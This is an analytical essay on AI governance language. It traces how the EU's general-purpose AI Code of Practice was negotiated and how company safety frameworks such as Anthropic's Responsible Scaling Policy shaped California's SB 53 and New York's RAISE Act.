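The Code could be an interlanguage or a boundary object, depending on what the groups that drafted it ended up sharing. Companies may also have negotiated it under the threat of the AI Act. That would explain why the groups cooperated, and it is compatible with either description.

Companies faced plenty of pressure. They had to obey the Act whether or not they signed the Code. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* promised signatories that enforcement would focus on whether they kept to the Code, which would be more predictable and involve less paperwork. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies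 to sign.

"Forcing" is too strong, because some companies refused all or part of the Code. According to TechInformed, Meta declined the whole Code, having called it too restrictive, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and complained of "overreach" in the rest. No Chinese company was on the list of signatories. Companies that refused the Code are still bound by the Act, so Meta must still show that it complies, but without an agreed method for doing so.

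The AI Office appointed the chairs and organised the meetings, whereas the government behind wartime radar mostly left the specialists alone. The experts wrote the text, but the companies were negotiating in front of the office that would later supervise them and enforce the rules.

The Code meets the easier conditions for a boundary object. Developers can use it to plan a release, the AI Office to check compliance, and campaigners to hold companies to their promises. Its Model Documentation Form, a fixed layout for information about a model, resembles the forms on which Grinnell's collectors recorded animals.

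Cooperation does not depend on the Code, however. Even without the Code, the Act would require companies and the AI Office to deal with each other, as Meta and the office do now. The Code makes those dealings easier and more predictable.

The Code is best described as a text negotiated under the threat of the AI Act, with the beginnings of a pidgin in its safety chapter. It has a few new terms and some rules for using them, roughly as one would expect of an early pidgin. It is not yet an interlanguage in the full sense, because companies and regulators show no sign of merging. Their separation may be desirable, since a regulator that merged with the companies could no longer supervise them.

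### Who shaped the wording

*European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that industry groups mostly found the text too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters deferred too much to technology companies. Some politicians behind the AI Act also pressed the Commission not to let the Code weaken it.

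Model developers did have more opportunities to speak. Besides the working groups, they had their own workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, beginning on 23 October 2024. The European Commission justified this by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to them. In *Participate in the drawing-up of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it promised to keep those discussions transparent, for example by giving minutes to all participants. During the last round, the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models.

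The Commission's reason is sound but incomplete. A drafter can't write a workable rule for training runs without talking to people who train models, and only a few companies train them at the largest scale. But reading the minutes is a poor substitute for attending the meeting. A campaigner who reads afterwards that a developer called a test impossible has lost the chance to ask whether it was impossible or merely expensive. The extra workshops came when the structure of the text was mostly settled.

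The treatment of discrimination supports the critics most clearly. Discrimination researchers could reasonably say that the Act protects fundamental rights, and that a compulsory item became optional while they were taking part in the drafting. Defenders could answer that other parts of the Act cover discrimination directly, such as its rules for hiring systems, and that the chapter works better if it concentrates on dangers from the most capable models. That is a respectable argument about where a rule belongs, but it does not show that the researchers had an equal say.

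Complaints from both sides do not show that the Code was balanced, since both might have complained even if industry had lost a few small points and campaigners several large ones. Researchers could learn more by checking which of the requests in each group's written comments the next draft adopted. They would also have to read the arguments, because a change that companies wanted might have been right for technical reasons.

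Wayne Cleghorn, a lawyer who took part in a working group, told TechInformed that the final text represented a consensus. He was probably right about the people who stayed in the process, but Meta's refusal to sign shows that the consensus did not include every large developer.

### After the signatures

If signatories follow the Code only because of the threat of the Act, they will probably do the minimum, use the Code's terms only in documents for the regulator, and lose interest if the Act weakens. If the pidgin is growing, engineers will probably use the terms in their own decisions, new staff will learn them, and people who had no part in the drafting will adopt them.

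The list of signatories is weak evidence for either prediction. Kroet (2025) counted 26 on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 for the whole Code in September, plus xAI for one chapter. All five large companies that Kroet named were still listed.

The list of signatories became shorter around August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. If the threat of fines were the only reason to sign, one might have expected the list to grow, though firms can leave for other reasons, such as no longer building general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may withdraw at any time but would still have to obey the Act. That the large developers still support the Code therefore mainly shows that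 they prefer it to complying with the Act in some other way.

The drafting group did not continue in its old form. The signatories set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently, and it has kept companies and officials discussing the text for at least a year after publication. Campaigners, copyright holders and academics helped to draft the Code, but the Taskforce is a forum for signatories and the AI Office. If contact languages are more stable where three or more groups meet, this narrower membership makes the Code's shared language less stable. A language settled between two parties is also easier for one of them to take over.

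However, the Taskforce is still working out what words mean. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), published by the digital-policy project CADE, reports that on 17 July 2026 the members discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which are passages in a company's safety framework that may let it go further because a competitor is already deploying a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

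The phrase shows why engineers and regulators need this kind of discussion. Suppose a rival's model already gives an amateur a 4% chance of carrying out a certain attack, and a new model would raise it to 5%. An engineer can truthfully call the marginal risk one percentage point, while an official may ask why anyone should accept 5%. If five companies each cite the previous release and add one point, the chance rises from 4% to 9%. The word "exceptional" is supposed to prevent this, but the Taskforce will have to agree on what counts as an exception.

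Model reports would be better evidence of how far the language has spread. The Code requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining how they assessed the risk and why they consider it acceptable. Companies need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether engineers write in the Code's terms or lawyers translate the engineers' findings at the end. If lawyers do, the company could stop using the terms as soon as the legal duty ended.

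The terms have spread somewhat beyond the Code. The framework on METR's website is organised around systemic risk tiers, and OpenAI's framework extends the phrase "systemic risks" to California's law. These are encouraging signs of wider use, but both documents deal with the same kind of legal duty. It would be stronger evidence if a researcher with no regulatory work used "systemic risk tier" because it described a result better than the older terms did.

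Training is less evident. Company staff presumably learn the terms on the job, as Shrager learned to talk about genes, but AI safety has no established course to make people fluent in both model evaluation and the Code. Such courses might appear if companies and regulators need enough recruits. Until then, most of the people who know the reasons for the Code's wording are those who helped to write it, and the thirteen experts finished drafting in July 2025.

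The next revision will test how much of this knowledge survives. The AI Office has to review the Code at least every two years, so a review is due by the middle of 2027, and signatories can decide whether to sign any updated version. If people who did not take part in the original drafting can revise the tiers without arguing again about what a tier is, the term will have become part of a working language.

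Formal standards will be a harder test of the Code's language. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act relies heavily on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write to show companies how to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says the standards are expected in August 2027 or later and describes the Code as especially important until then. If the standards adopt the Code's tiers, they could codify its language as the waveguide handbook codified radar's. If they use other terms, companies will have little legal reason to keep the Code's, and those who do will keep them because they are useful.

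## When one side's terms become the other's: company safety frameworks in law

California and New York have put into law the idea, already used by AI companies, that a developer should say which capabilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards it will have ready by the time a model has them. The EU's drafters argued over their version for nine months, but American legislators found most of the vocabulary ready-made. The American legislators' dealings with developers might therefore belong to the subversive type, in which one group's language displaces the other's under pressure.

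### Two kinds of pressure

Collins and colleagues include the subversive type in their 2017 diagram but do not discuss an example of it. The pressure behind it could be punishment, as on the galley, or a lack of alternatives, as with VHS.

A legislature can punish an AI developer that ignores its terms. Developers have no such power over legislatures, but they know far more about their models, so legislators who want a workable bill may depend on the companies' terms to define what it should cover. Classifying the relationship as subversive would require evidence that one side had little choice and that its own way of describing the problem has gone out of use.

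### From company policy to statute

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that matched dangerous capabilities with security measures and limits on release. A model needed the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs that it could replicate itself. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards.

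Anthropic had borrowed much of this. It modelled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, and it credited ARC Evals, the non-profit now called METR, with the wider idea of a responsible scaling policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies.

Governments then helped to spread the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments left out Anthropic's numbered levels and let each company choose its own thresholds.

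California took a less direct route. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for a policy framework, and their June 2025 report became the basis for a new bill, SB 53. State Assembly staff described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025).

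New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, in a version that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York therefore borrowed largely from another state, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for both states' laws and for the EU's AI Act.

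### What the legislators kept

The basic arrangement of thresholds and safeguards stayed the same at each step, but the amount of harm that counts as a catastrophe and the consequence of crossing a threshold changed.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in view | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe" risks, with no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | For example, existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems |
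| Who sets the thresholds | Anthropic | Each company | Each developer | Anthropic |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Do not develop or deploy the model | Follow the developer's own framework | Delay in two competitive situations |

In SB 53, California's legislators took over the company term "catastrophic risk" and gave it a much wider meaning. For example, if a model could give expert help to someone who releases a chemical weapon that kills 80 people, the risk of that attack is catastrophic under SB 53, but the attack is far smaller than the examples in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

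Anthropic did not adopt SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" in return. In a footnote to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it uses the term "in its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition". It deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so its staff can now use the term in one sense when writing for the state and in another when writing for the company. In a subversive zone, one of the two meanings would have disappeared. Keeping both is closer to the enforced type, in which the weaker side keeps its own language.

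### Words and grammar

Galison suspects that in some unequal exchanges the weaker group supplies the rules for combining words and the stronger group supplies the words. The central rule in company frameworks, which came from developers and ARC Evals, is that if a model reaches a given threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. This rule works like a grammar because anyone who knows it can apply it to a danger that nobody has discussed yet. If the legislature is the stronger party because it can impose fines, Galison's pattern implies that the legislature would supply the words.

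The texts only partly fit this pattern. SB 53 contains new legal terms, such as "large frontier developer", but "catastrophic risk" and "threshold" were already in company documents. The legislators' main contribution was to decide how much damage counts. They also left out the half of the rule that requires a developer to stop when safeguards are missing, though the law does require it to describe how it sets thresholds and applies safeguards. Galison only suspects that the pattern holds, so one poor fit hardly refutes it.

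Tracing individual phrases can also mislead. Anthropic described its policy in 2023 as "a series of technical and organizational protocols", and SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. The statute's wording resembles the company's, but the company's may itself have come from law. The EU's data protection law of 2016 already required "technical and organisational measures", an expression company lawyers would have known well.

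Galison compares this kind of shared ground to Times Square, which is no more on Broadway than on Seventh Avenue. The comparison fits the threshold vocabulary because biosafety officials, a non-profit, several companies and two legislatures all contributed to it. This doesn't show who had the most influence on the resulting laws, since a group can shape a law without having invented its terms.

### The promise that changed

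Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 did. It dropped the general promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic explained that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

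Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

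Neither covers a close rival with weak safeguards, a situation Anthropic says looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but outsiders can't hold the company to a pause it hasn't committed to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic can fairly answer that it announced the change and gave its reasons, though that doesn't help anyone who had already acted on the promises.

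Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has kept more of its original vocabulary than of its original commitment. Version 3.0 still lists capability thresholds, but it uses the term "ASL" (AI Safety Level) only for the protections on existing models. For future models, it calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, because Anthropic found lists of required controls too rigid.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had also said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. So engineers may be finding thresholds less useful just as legislators have started to require them. If developers eventually stop using thresholds in their own decisions, SB 53 will still require them to write about thresholds. Companies would then be using the language of thresholds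 only to communicate with the state.

### A duty to keep one's own rules

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, such as failing to publish or update the framework. Failing to follow it is also a violation. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and justifies it.

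In a hypothetical case, a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that can find serious flaws in common software without first checking users' identities. On 1 March its newest model passes that threshold, but the identity checks are not ready.

- If the developer releases the model on 10 March anyway, it has broken its framework and the state can seek a penalty.
- If it first rewrites the framework on 5 March to allow release with monitoring alone, and publishes the change and its reasons by 4 April, it has probably obeyed the law.

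The law punishes a developer for violating its own safety framework, but largely lets the developer decide what the framework says. The same model, posing the same danger, could therefore violate one framework and comply with another.

Something similar happened on a very small scale before the law existed. Anthropic's 2023 policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued, plausibly, that the shorter interval led to rushed and poorer tests. Under SB 53, a similar delay could be a violation if the deadline were in the framework the law requires, but extending the interval would be allowed.

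Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly so that transparency commitments "can’t be abandoned quietly later", as the company put it in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025). A company can still abandon a commitment under the law, but the change becomes public. The law also doesn't necessarily cover the promise Anthropic dropped. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that the company had published a separate plan for SB 53, covering cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control. That plan doesn't include pledges made only in the voluntary policy, though a misleading public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could still break the law.

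This gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will pause" risks a penalty it could avoid by writing "we will consider appropriate measures". The penalty is small, since the duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of their revenue. But lawyers tend to remove even small legal risks, and they can do so here by making the wording vaguer.

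The law does have some force. Employees and journalists can compare a company's published framework with what the company does. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can sue, and once they have made an initial case, the developer has to prove that it acted lawfully. That may deter a developer more than the fine.

Still, nothing has replaced the original promise to stop. SB 53 lets each developer decide when to stop. Anthropic now says that stopping works only if others stop too, and that outside bodies would probably be best placed to judge whether a developer's safety argument is good enough. No American law gives an outside body that job, so a company can obey California's law and its own policy and still train a model whose risks it considers too high.

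### Capture or borrowing

Critics could call this capture, meaning that the companies now control the rules that are supposed to control them. Developers choose the thresholds and the safeguards, and can revise both. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new one better matched the danger. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from 2026. A legislature can't debate changes at that speed, so in practice the companies decide what the law's general words mean. Anthropic praised SB 53 for giving developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures.

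The stricter alternatives also failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and New York gave up much of its original bill. If legislators can pass only the rules that companies already follow, they have little real choice, and the subversive type requires that lack of choice.

Legislators can reply that technical law usually starts from industry practice, as building codes draw on the practice of good builders, and that a rule protects no one if nobody knows how to follow it. Writing the best firms' practices into law also forces developers that never cared about thresholds to publish some. And California's legislators did not simply copy the companies' terms, since they set a much lower figure for what counts as a catastrophe.

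The failure of the stricter bills also counts against the subversive reading. Legislators had no trouble describing a ban on unreasonably dangerous models, and New York's legislature passed one, but the governor was unwilling to sign it. Capture of that kind is about power, and it can happen between people who understand each other perfectly. There is a strong case that companies had too much influence over the content of these laws, but it is much less clear that legislators have lost the language to ask for something else.

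### Who defines the problem

A vocabulary can also favour some people without anyone intending it. In *Making problems*, Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025) examine how this happened when they tried to map research on AI ethics. Their team included sociologists, computer scientists, an anthropologist and a philosopher. Their first search, for papers that mentioned both artificial intelligence and ethics, found only 1,287. They then assigned points to a longer list of terms and kept the 5,455 papers that scored at least five for AI and five for ethics.

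The points determined who counted as part of the field. "Fair" and its variants earned four ethics points, "risk" three, "bias" two and "safety" one. A paper on machine-learning algorithms that used "fair" and "bias" would score six and be included, while one that used "risk" and "safety" would score four and be left out. Nobody on the team set out to exclude safety researchers, but Moats and colleagues recognised that each way of drawing the boundary favoured certain people and disciplines.

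The same issue came up when Moats and colleagues showed their maps to two groups of five to seven specialists. One participant recalled a social scientist who refused to define key terms so that everyone could connect with them, and felt that this ended the discussion. Another participant, a social scientist, replied that finding out where a term is unclear is part of the work. Moats and colleagues conclude that settling meanings in advance may favor disciplines that start from definitions over those that start from observation. They also apply Collins and colleagues' scheme and find that AI ethics arguably has no shared language yet, though it may have ambassadors.

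This is one team's reflection on one project, so it can't establish who defines problems in AI policy. It does suggest looking at statutory definitions, because a statute has to settle meanings in advance, and developers and safety researchers had definitions ready when legislators needed them. Anthropic's 2023 policy described "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" as important but outside its scope. SB 53 has a similar limit, since it counts only harm from a single incident. A hiring model that turned away qualified people for ten years would fall outside both. The legislators may have had their own reason for the limit, because it is easier to prove who caused a single incident than who caused job losses over a decade.

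The companies' vocabulary has become the standard way to regulate catastrophic risk in two states, but legislators have kept other ways of talking about AI. ZwillGen notes that some states are considering bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions, none of which depend on capability thresholds.

California will soon provide a better test. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of serious incidents reported by developers and the public. If officials describe a danger that no company framework mentions, and legislators act on it, the state still has a language of its own. If several summaries in a row use only the companies' categories while outside researchers keep reporting harms that don't fit them, the subversive label will be much harder to reject.
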